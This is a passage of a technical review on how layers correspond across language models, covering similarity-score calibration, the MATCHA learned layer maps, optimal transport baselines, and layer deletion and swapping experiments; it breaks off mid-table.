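Gröger and colleagues turn their shuffling test into a calibrated score. They apply the same shuffle to all layers and repeat the search at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. A best score s then becomes

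(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. Even with τ at 0.009, a best match of 0.4 would only fall to 0.39.

The correction affected CKA much more than mutual k-NN. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured the correlation between each pair's best score and the language model's ability. The correction reduced that correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for mutual k-NN. It is therefore more important for studies that match language model layers with CKA than for Wolfram and Schein's study.

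The correction applies to the best-match scores in their paper. They use the highest score each layer reaches to support their claim that every layer has a similar counterpart in other models, but a layer compared with 80 others has more chances of a high score than a layer compared with 16. The diagonal pattern does not need the correction because it is a comparison between cells of the same matrix. These cells all have the same chance level, so chance does not make high scores more likely near the diagonal.

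Calibration tests whether two layers are related at all, and nearly every late layer of Llama 3.1 70B would pass, so it can't identify the best match. That requires checking whether one layer scores higher than nearby layers by more than sampling error. If the share of common neighbours varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, a score averaged over 2,048 texts has a standard error of about 0.004, and the scores of late layers could easily differ by less than that. Recomputing the best match on random subsets of the texts would show how much the chosen layer varies.

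### Whether all depths match equally well

Wolfram and Schein found that best-match scores barely changed with depth, with middle layers as similar across models as early and late ones. Later studies found otherwise. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 207 cross-family pairs drawn from 23 language models. It also used mutual k-NN with k = 10, rescaled so that chance is zero, and found that similarity rises with depth.

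*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) found that agreement between models falls in the early layers and partly recovers by the last. It correlated the distances between 160 short texts in one model with those in another, at the same relative depth in both. The correlation was at least 0.90 before the first layer, where models are bound to agree because the texts share words. It was lowest a quarter of the way through, between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network, and about 0.65 at the final layer.

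Part of the disagreement may come from how these studies choose the layers to compare. Wolfram and Schein let each layer find its best match anywhere in the other model. A comparison at equal relative depth gives a lower score when the best match is at a different depth. If early layers do match closer to one to one, this would lower scores mostly in the first half of the network, where the dip is. This is only a guess, and recomputing the scores with a free choice of layer would test it.

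Which layers match best also depends on the similarity measure. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, with Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Under SVCCA, which measures linear correlations between the main directions of two representations, the middle layers matched best. The highest score, 0.73, was between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, whereas relative depth would have predicted layer 23. Under another measure in the same paper, the strongest matches were among the early and late layers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites Wolfram and Schein in support of matching by relative depth, but still calls the evidence from language models "somewhat messier" than the evidence from vision.

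Layers that match well by mutual k-NN can still disagree about the distances between neighbouring texts. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the second-to-last layers of 16 models by correlating the ranks of the distances between texts. On two collections of web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only about 0.10 over each text's nearest 0.5%, the same share as ten neighbours out of 2,047. Mutual k-NN can be high despite this low correlation because it measures only which texts are in the neighbourhood, not how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern between vision and language models, which increasingly agreed on neighbours but not on local distances. A probe that depends on small distances between similar texts could therefore fail on a layer that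 matches well by mutual k-NN.

### Other inputs, translation and instruction tuning

The diagonal also depends on the input text. It held for film reviews and other web text but disappeared when Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. The models still shared many neighbours, but every early or late layer of one model resembled every early or late layer of the other, and the middle layers matched poorly. The early and late layers were grouping strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" had other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours. A high score between an early layer and a late one can therefore come from a trivial feature that both encode.

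Something similar may help early layers match on ordinary text. Wu and Khosla gave one model intact sentences and the other the same sentences with the words scrambled. Scrambling hardly lowered the agreement in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network. At the second-to-last layer, scrambling cut the correlation from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing cut it only to 0.44. Agreement between early layers seems to depend mainly on which words are present. That fits the idea that early layers parse the input, but it also means their one-to-one match is not evidence of more complex shared processing.

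When one model read passages from books in English and the other read the same passages in German, scores fell and only a faint diagonal remained. The middle layers of the two models were more like each other than like early or late layers.

Instruction tuning, further training that makes a model better at following instructions, produced a mismatch that appeared only on some inputs. Wolfram and Schein compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, which both have 42 layers. The two versions matched strongly at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction following. Wolfram and Schein leave open whether those layers perform the computations that instruction tuning changes or whether Google's training procedure altered only the later layers. Someone who matched the two models on web text would see no problem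 in the late layers, and could then move a probe there and use it on instructions, where the match is much weaker.

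## Forty-two pairs of language models: learned maps that give a layer several counterparts

Wolfram and Schein looked for each layer's best match in another model. If a deep model uses four layers to do what a shallow model does in one, no single match is right, and a set of weights over several layers might describe the correspondence better. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) train a small network called MATCHA to find such weights. MATCHA predicts the activations of a target language model from those of a source model. For each target layer, it gives every source layer a weight, which can change from prompt to prompt.

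### How MATCHA works

Sudakov and colleagues run the same prompt through both models and record the final token's activations at every layer. This gives a table Xₛ with one row per source layer and a table Xₜ with one row per target layer. They rescale each layer by its own mean and standard deviation so that layers with large activations don't dominate training. They then train MATCHA to predict Xₜ from Xₛ.

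Each target layer has a query, a vector that is learned in training and then stays fixed. The query cannot depend on the target's activations, since those are what MATCHA has to predict. Each source layer has a key, which a learned matrix W_K computes from that layer's activations on the current prompt. Comparing queries with keys gives the layer map:

α = softmax(Q(XₛW_K)ᵀ / √d)

Q holds the queries, and d is the length of each query. The softmax makes the entries in each row of α positive and makes them sum to 1, so row l gives each source layer's weight for target layer l. Multiplying α by Xₛ gives a weighted average of the source layers for each target layer.

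The averages are still in the source model's coordinates. A second learned matrix W converts them, and a small feed-forward network FF adds a correction:

Z = αXₛW, prediction = Z + FF(Z)

W and FF are the same for all layers, so only α varies between layers. Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the mean squared difference between the prediction and Xₜ.

A made-up case with three source layers and two target layers shows the first half of this. Let queries and keys be single numbers (d = 1), let the target layers have queries −1 and 1, and let W_K subtract a layer's first coordinate from its second. On prompt A the source layers have activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), so their keys are −1, 0 and 1. The first target layer's scores are then 1, 0 and −1, and the softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted average is

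0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 2) = (1, 0.42)

On prompt B the source model reaches (1, 2) one layer earlier, so its keys are −1, 1 and 1. The second target layer now gives equal weight to source layers 2 and 3.

| Layer map | Target layer | Source layer 1 | Source layer 2 | Source layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA, prompt A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| MATCHA, prompt A | 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
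| MATCHA, prompt B | 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| MATCHA, prompt B | 2 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Relative depth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative depth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last-n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last-n | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row of a learned map sums to 1, so the map always assigns counterparts to a target layer, even if that layer does something the source model never does. Only a large prediction error at that layer would indicate the mismatch.

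### Other ways to choose the weights

Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, use relative depth to copy small trained add-ons from one model to another. Their rule rounds down:

recipient layer = ⌊(recipient's layer count / donor's layer count) × donor layer⌋

Layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B would be matched to layer 22 of Mistral-Small, whereas ordinary rounding gives 23. Last-n matching, which pairs layers by counting back from the last one, also gives each layer one counterpart. A separate linear map is fitted for each pair of layers by least squares.

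Sudakov and colleagues also tried a baseline that takes the weights from a similarity score. They computed CKA between every source and target layer and applied a softmax to the scores. Because CKA lies between 0 and 1, the resulting weights are nearly equal. A layer scoring 0.9 gets only 1.8 times the weight of a layer scoring 0.3. They list no setting for this baseline that would sharpen the weights, so each target layer probably got something close to an average of all the source layers. The scores are also doubtful. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at middle layers CKA is higher for untrained, randomly initialised models than for trained ones.

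Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move a quantity from a set of origins to a set of destinations. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply it twice. (Sudakov and colleagues call the method hierarchical optimal transport.) The first step matches individual coordinates for each pair of layers and gives a cost C(l, m), which is low when the coordinates of layers l and m respond alike across inputs. The second step finds the layer weights P(l, m) that minimise

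Σ P(l, m) C(l, m)

Each of the L layers in one model must send out a total of 1/L, and each of the M layers in the other must receive 1/M. The best plan is always one-to-one when the models have equal depth, but otherwise some layers have to share. In the made-up case, each source layer sends out 1/3 and each target layer receives 1/2, so at least one source layer must be split, even if it resembles only one of the targets.

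Shah and Khosla found that a layer of a shallow language model spreads its weight over several consecutive layers of a deeper one, and they take this as a sign that the deeper model does the same work in more steps. The totals weaken this conclusion, because they would force some spreading whatever the layers did. Early layers also matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, which is better evidence because the method doesn't impose an order.

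Dynamic time warping does impose one. It aligns two sequences of different length by stretching them. The alignment starts with both models' first layers, ends with their last, and at each step moves forward by one layer in either model or in both. With δ(i, j) for the difference between layer i of one model and layer j of the other, the lowest total difference up to that point is

D(i, j) = δ(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

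Moving forward in only one model gives a layer several counterparts. No layer can be skipped, and the order never reverses.

Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, compared 43 language models from ten families. They described each layer by how much each of 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, affects the distances between sentences. This gives a distance between whole models, not a map from one model's activations to another's. The features predicted the distances between sentences best in the middle layers, and the peak came at a similar relative depth in models of the same family but at a different one in other families. If that holds beyond their artificial sentences about relative clauses, matching layers by relative depth should work better within a family than between families.

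### Results on seven models

Sudakov and colleagues used seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Layers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 |

Each model is the source for each of the others, which gives 42 ordered pairs. The prompts came from LIMA, a small collection of varied instructions with 1,030 training and 300 test prompts. In the results, "smaller" and "larger" refer to the number of layers, so Qwen2.5-3B counts as larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Eighteen pairs go from a shallower model to a deeper one, 18 go the other way, and six are between two models with 28 layers each.

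The main measure is Recall@1, the share of test prompts whose predicted activations are closer to the target model's real activations for the same prompt than to those for any other prompt. Guessing at random among 300 prompts would give 0.003.

| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
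| Last-n | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| CKA weights | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

The relative-depth baseline is the fairest comparison for MATCHA because it replaces only α. Command-V uses the same layer pairs as that baseline but scores lower, so its problem is the conversion between coordinates. It fits its separate linear maps to at most 1,030 prompts, while the activations have between 1,536 and 4,096 coordinates, so least squares can fit the training prompts perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Even so, Command-V had the best Recall@1 on seven of the 42 model pairs.

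Optimal transport probably fails for a similar reason. It matches coordinates one by one, but the axes of two residual streams don't correspond. Shah and Khosla found that allowing a rotation first raised their score for one pair of vision transformers from 0.353 to 0.778, but this took too much compute for language models. The near-zero recall is therefore weak evidence about the layer weights.

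MATCHA's lead over relative depth is 0.122 from shallower to deeper models and 0.106 at equal depth. Between two 28-layer models, relative depth simply pairs layers with the same number. Most of the gain therefore can't come from handling a difference in depth. It could come from models of equal depth doing the same work at different layers, or from the extra information in a mixture. The gains were largest between families, which fits the first explanation and the results of Jalouzot and colleagues. (Small differences in the table mean little. Last-n and relative depth are the same map at equal depth, yet they score 0.716 and 0.727.)

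Recall@1 may also reflect late layers more than early ones. Sudakov and colleagues define the distance over all layers together, without rescaling them, so layers with longer vectors count for more, and residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth. A related score based on the target's next-token predictions rose much less, from 0.435 to 0.449 between shallower and deeper models.

The learned maps, averaged over prompts, mostly follow the relative-depth line, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the models differ in depth, the band curves away from the line around the middle of the network, as it might if the shallower model compresses the deeper one's middle layers. Maps to or from Gemma are less clear, and predictions involving Gemma are worse. These maps describe only the last token of a prompt and could look different at other positions.

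### Whether a mixture means shared computation

Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many. Their most direct test kept only the k source layers with the highest weights for each target layer. With k = 1, every retrieval score was much lower, and no value of k did as well as the full map. But they appear to have trimmed maps that were already trained. The shared matrix W had been trained to convert mixtures of layers, so it would handle a single layer badly even if that layer were the right counterpart. Training a new W for the best single layers would be a fairer test.

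A mixture of source layers can also predict better than a single layer when no computation is spread over several layers. Suppose a target layer holds a quantity s, and two neighbouring source layers each hold s plus an independent error with variance 0.2. Predicting s from either layer gives a mean squared error of 0.2, and predicting it from their average gives 0.1. Real neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the gain would be smaller, but the mixture would still predict better.

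Shah and Khosla's results suggest that this matters in practice. As a control, they shuffled their layer map so that each layer was predicted from the mixture meant for another.

| Pair of models | Optimal transport | Shuffled mixtures | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
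| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The scores are correlations between predicted and real activations on held-out text. In four of the six pairs, a mixture of the wrong layers beat the best single layer. Shuffling had a far larger effect on brain scans of two people looking at the same photographs, with regions of the visual cortex in place of layers, lowering the score from 0.244 to 0.135. The method can evidently detect a sharp correspondence, but between language models it finds only a weak preference for the right layers.

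In MATCHA's experiments, odd pairings can similarly have little effect on prediction error. With Qwen2.5-3B as source and Llama-3.2-1B as target, relative depth pairs Llama's first layer with Qwen's second, while last-n pairs it with Qwen's layer 21. The validation errors were 0.1348 and 0.1375, respectively, a 2% difference. The choice mattered more within the Llama family, where the errors from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-1B were 0.1228 and 0.1483.

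MATCHA also can't isolate what a single layer adds. That would mean subtracting the stream before the layer, which takes a negative weight, and a softmax gives only positive ones. MATCHA can only average accumulated streams, so a band of weights doesn't show which source layers do what the target layer does.

The best evidence against the averaging explanation is that MATCHA does better when its weights depend on the prompt. If it only averaged out errors in neighbouring layers, fixed weights should do just as well. Sudakov and colleagues trained a version with a single learned map for all prompts, and its Recall@1 averaged 0.71 over the 42 pairs, compared with about 0.83 for the full version. Relative depth, which gives each layer one counterpart, averaged 0.72, so learning a fixed mixture brought no improvement. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that layers may correspond differently for different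 inputs, as in the made-up case, where the source model finishes its computation earlier on prompt B.

Another of their tests complicates this. They averaged the trained, prompt-dependent maps over a set of held-out prompts and used that average for every test prompt. On Precision@1, which starts from the real activations and looks for the nearest prediction, the average map came first for 21 pairs and the prompt-dependent version for 19. Prompt-dependent weights seem to help training find a good map, and for many pairs that map works about as well when it is fixed for all prompts. For other pairs the average map does much worse. From Qwen2.5-3B to Gemma-2-2B, Recall@1 was 0.782 with prompt-dependent weights and 0.278 with the average map. The correspondence may vary with the input for some pairs, but a feed-forward network trained with one set of weights can also fail with another because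 the inputs are unfamiliar.

Better retrieval doesn't guarantee that a probe transfers better. Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes on the target model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, then applied the best one to source activations mapped into the target. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

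| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

When the source was the deeper model, MATCHA's advantage over relative depth was 0.004, less than the 0.007 its own result varied between training runs, although its Recall@1 was 0.09 higher. Optimal transport came within 0.015 of relative depth in every group despite near-zero recall. A linear probe uses only one direction in one layer, so it can work on predictions that are wrong in most other respects.

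## Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Similarity scores and learned maps compare activations while both models run normally, so they cannot show whether a model depends on a particular layer. Researchers test this by deleting the layer or moving it. If a model predicts text about as well without layer 20, or with layers 20 and 21 swapped, it is hard to say what a counterpart of layer 20 in another model would have to do.

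### Deleting or swapping a single layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on every layer of eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. To delete a layer, they left out its contribution, so the next layer received the stream unchanged. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer l + 1 before layer l. Without retraining, they compared the altered model's next-token predictions with the original's on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

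Models with deleted or swapped layers kept 72 to 95% of their top-1 accuracy, which Lad and colleagues measure by how often the altered and original models agree on the most likely next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The researchers take this as a sign that some operations can run in either order.

The 72 to 95% range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. Swapping the last two layers was about as damaging in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

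### Four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages. The other measurements cover 16 models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Some of these measurements use the logit lens, which gets a provisional next-token prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's output matrix to the stream there, as if that layer were the last.

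| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features such as a word's meaning in context | Probes for word meaning work best in middle layers, where provisional predictions are still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, predictions become more certain, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
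| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | In the last few layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Two experiments support the existence of the later stages. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used a group of promoting neurons did better than probes that used only one, which is what we would expect if the neurons work as an ensemble. In the other experiment, blocks of five layers were run twice. Repeating a block in the second half of a model made its predictions more certain, and repeating one at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

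The deletions only separate a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling is inside the robust middle, so locating it depends on the probes and the logit lens. Csordás and colleagues also question the evidence for detokenization. When attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth, later layers may be attending to more distant tokens, or they may just be spreading their attention over more tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

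Even if the four stages are real, they only match groups of layers, so any layer within a stage could still be the counterpart.

### Skipping, shuffling and repeating many layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered whole runs of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and tested the altered models on science questions, common-sense questions, word prediction and GSM8K. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

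| Change to the middle layers | What the model computes |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All layers receive the same input, the model averages their outputs, and the whole step runs three times |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in shuffled order |
| Reverse order | Each layer runs once, last to first |
| Parallel | As in looped parallel, but only once |
| Skip | No middle layer runs |
| Repeat | Copies of the centre layer replace all the others |

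Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so they still contribute something useful when out of order. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did much more harm than skipping them, which is hard to explain if the middle layers all do the same thing.

The parallel result makes more sense once one works out what averaging does. If f₁ to f_M are the contributions of M layers that all receive x, the average of their outputs is

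x + (1/M) × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

Each layer's contribution is therefore only 1/M of its normal size. Repeating the step makes up for the loss, and M runs would restore roughly the full sum if the layers barely affected one another. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of runs grew about linearly with M.

They also compared the activations of different layers and found a group of similar layers at the beginning, a large one in the middle and a small one at the end. The beginning group had two layers in Llama 2 7B and three in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, while the end group had one or two in both. If the end group stays this small in larger models, matching by relative depth can pair layers from different groups, as happens in the speech models.

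Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, where the drop was largest. According to Csordás and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but that this did not hold for mathematics. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports zero accuracy on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, after deleting or inserting a layer.

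Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning depends more on layer order. The answer format may also contribute, because a worked solution needs many good predictions in a row, while a multiple-choice question needs only one. If an altered model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, it will reproduce 50 consecutive tokens only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Most changed tokens may be harmless rewordings, but one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs that Llama 3.1 70B uses later layers for harder mathematics problems and found none, which is some evidence against the idea that harder problems need a longer chain of layers.

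### Swaps in newer models

The deletions and swaps described so far were done on models from 2023 or earlier. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. Garcia compares exchanging two layers with copying one over the other. Exchanging them keeps both layers and changes only their order, while copying removes one and repeats the other. Garcia scores both tests by KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's, with 0 meaning no change.

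The two models behaved differently. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart. Exchanging the layers gave a score below 0.10 for 18 pairs, but copying never scored below 0.171. Many of Qwen3's layers can therefore run in either order but cannot replace each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying scored below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs, and exchanging always scored lower than copying.

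Garcia then used each test to choose layers to delete, and measured the increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. (Garcia counts layers from 0.)

| Model | Test used to choose | Layers deleted | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Exchange | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Copy | 32 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Copy | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
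| Llama 3.1 8B | Exchange | 25 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Copy | 11 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exchange | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Copy | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |

The last two rows suggest that Llama 3.1 8B has no single set of redundant layers. The sets deleted in those rows have no layer in common, and one is around a third of the way through the network while the other is near four fifths, yet deleting either raises perplexity by about the same amount. Deleting layers 10, 11 and 25 instead raised it by only 28.3%. CKA was a poor guide to which layers to delete from Qwen3-8B. Deleting layer 7, the one chosen using CKA, raised perplexity by 9.6%.

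Garcia's results also partly support the idea that deeper models tolerate changes better. The lowest copying score fell from 0.099 in the 12-layer GPT-2 to 0.036 with 24 layers and 0.017 with 36, but rose slightly to 0.020 with 48. The 48-layer model also had fewer neighbouring pairs below 0.05 than the 36-layer model (10 against 26). The deeper GPT-2 models also have more parameters, so depth may not be what helps.

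The study is a preprint by a single author, and the perplexities of the Qwen and Llama models were measured on only about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Perplexity can also hide losses on particular tasks. After one deletion, Qwen3-8B kept about 96% of its accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks but only 75% on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the exact last word of a passage.

### Late layers and later tokens

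Csordás and colleagues measured how layers depend on one another in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer s and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer l changed:

‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c(l) is layer l's normal contribution and c′(l) is its contribution when layer s is missing. The measure takes the largest value over all tokens and problems, because some layers may matter only occasionally.

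Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers contributed a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed later contributions much less, but affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to improve the predictions without depending much on each other's output.

In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effects only on the tokens after it. The second half of the network then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. This fits the drop in layer contributions around the middle of this model, which is especially pronounced for attention, the only route from one token to another. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers refine the prediction for the current token and do not compute results for later tokens to use. (The text is fixed in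 this experiment. When a model is writing, a late layer can still affect everything that follows by changing which token the model picks.)

Two layers on either side of this midpoint can have very similar activations but different causal roles. Changing the stream at an early layer can alter how the model processes the rest of the text, while the same change at a late layer mostly alters the next token.

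### Layers with no fixed order

When layers barely depend on each other, matching them runs into a basic difficulty. Let x be the stream entering two neighbouring layers that contribute f₁ and f₂. In the normal order, the result is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

and with the layers swapped it is

x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x))

The difference between the two is

[f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)] − [f₁(x + f₂(x)) − f₁(x)]

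The first bracket is the effect of f₁'s output on f₂, and the second is the effect of f₂'s output on f₁. If both are small, either order gives approximately x + f₁(x) + f₂(x). A small first bracket is enough for the layers to run in parallel, but a harmless swap usually requires both to be small, because swapping gives f₁ an input it never received in training.

Now suppose a shallower model has one layer, g, that contributes f₁ + f₂. In a made-up case, x is (10, 0, 0), f₁ adds 1 to the second coordinate, and f₂ adds 1 to the third.

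| Model | Stream after one layer | Stream after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, f₁ first | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 1) |
| Deep, f₂ first | (10, 0, 1) | (10, 1, 1) |
| Shallow, g only | (10, 1, 1) | none |

Matching by activations pairs g with the second layer of either deep model, since the streams there are identical. But that layer contributes f₂ in one model and f₁ in the other. Matching by contributions is also ambiguous, because the contribution of g has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both f₁ and f₂. The two deep models compute the same function, yet a probe that reads the second coordinate works from the first layer in one and only from the second layer in the other. Ten such layers could be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Training produces one of these orders, and a second model could have a different order and the same final output.

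A harmless swap doesn't prove that two layers are independent, because swapping identical layers changes nothing, however strongly each depends on the other's output. Garcia infers independence from harmless swaps, which is invalid when the layers are identical. Identical layers probably don't explain the result for Qwen3-8B, because copying one layer over the other did harm the model, and it wouldn't have if the layers were identical.

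### Why a deletion can be harmless

One possible reason is that the two layers contribute the same thing and one copy is enough, so the model can lose either. Copying one over the other should then be harmless, while deleting both should do much more damage than the two separate deletions suggest. The copying results for Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 count against this explanation. Those for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with it but don't establish it, since copying would also be harmless if both contributions were small and had nothing in common.

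Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time from the 24-layer GPT-2 raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Deleting all three raised perplexity by 22.3%, more than the 18% expected if their effects on the loss simply added up. The layers therefore seem slightly redundant, but if they were full duplicates, deleting any one of them would have barely raised perplexity.

Later layers may also compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Deleting layer s changes the final stream by

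−c(s) + Σ [c′(l) − c(l)], summed over the later layers l

If the sum is close to c(s), the later layers have restored what the deletion removed. Lad and colleagues suggest self-repair as one possible cause of the robustness they found. In the skipping experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed the later layers' contributions, so self-repair is an unlikely explanation there. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot, but the experiment measured only the size of the change, so the later layers could have been repairing the damage or passing it on. A direct test is to delete the layer while holding all later contributions at their normal values. If the predictions get worse than after an ordinary deletion, the later layers were compensating.

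A third possibility is that each layer makes a small correction that depends little on the others. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue for a version of this in which the layers act like an ensemble. Each layer's correction has the same mean but a different error, and the errors partly cancel when the corrections add up. The average of ℓ independent errors has a variance proportional to 1/ℓ, so if the loss grows with the square of the remaining error, it should also fall as 1/ℓ. Liu and colleagues compare this with two alternatives, in which layers either build increasingly abstract results on top of one another or take small steps along a smooth path.

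In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by close to 90°, while the middle layers turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to each other. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Across Pythia models of different depth, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This fits both the ensemble and smooth-path explanations, but not the idea that a deeper model adds new levels of abstraction. The directions of successive updates were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path.

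Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with width m and depth ℓ, trained on D tokens:

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data are. The fit gave α = 0.98 ± 0.08, β = 1.2 ± 0.3 and γ = 0.30 ± 0.01. With β at 1.2, doubling the depth divides the depth term by 2.3. Across the stated range for β, this factor varies from 1.9 to 2.8.

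This law is less certain than its average error of 0.4% suggests. The fit has seven free parameters and about 200 data points, which researchers reconstructed from the Chinchilla models, a series trained to study how loss falls with scale. If width and depth mostly grew together in that series, it would be hard to separate their effects. An exponent near 1 also doesn't rule out explanations other than the ensemble. Liu and colleagues trained small artificial networks to imitate a smooth process, and the exponent was also near 1 early in training and rose to 3 only later. With a noisy process it was about 1. Those networks had no attention, so they resemble language models only loosely.

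Liu and colleagues describe the middle layers as functionally similar, but Sun and colleagues found that repeating the centre layer does damage. These findings seem to conflict, but a made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose ten layers each make a contribution of length 1, and any two contributions have a cosine similarity of 0.1. A shared part then accounts for 0.1 of each contribution's squared length, and an independent error accounts for the other 0.9.

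| Change to the ten layers | Distance from the normal result |
|---|---|
| Skip all ten | √(100 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) = 4.4 |
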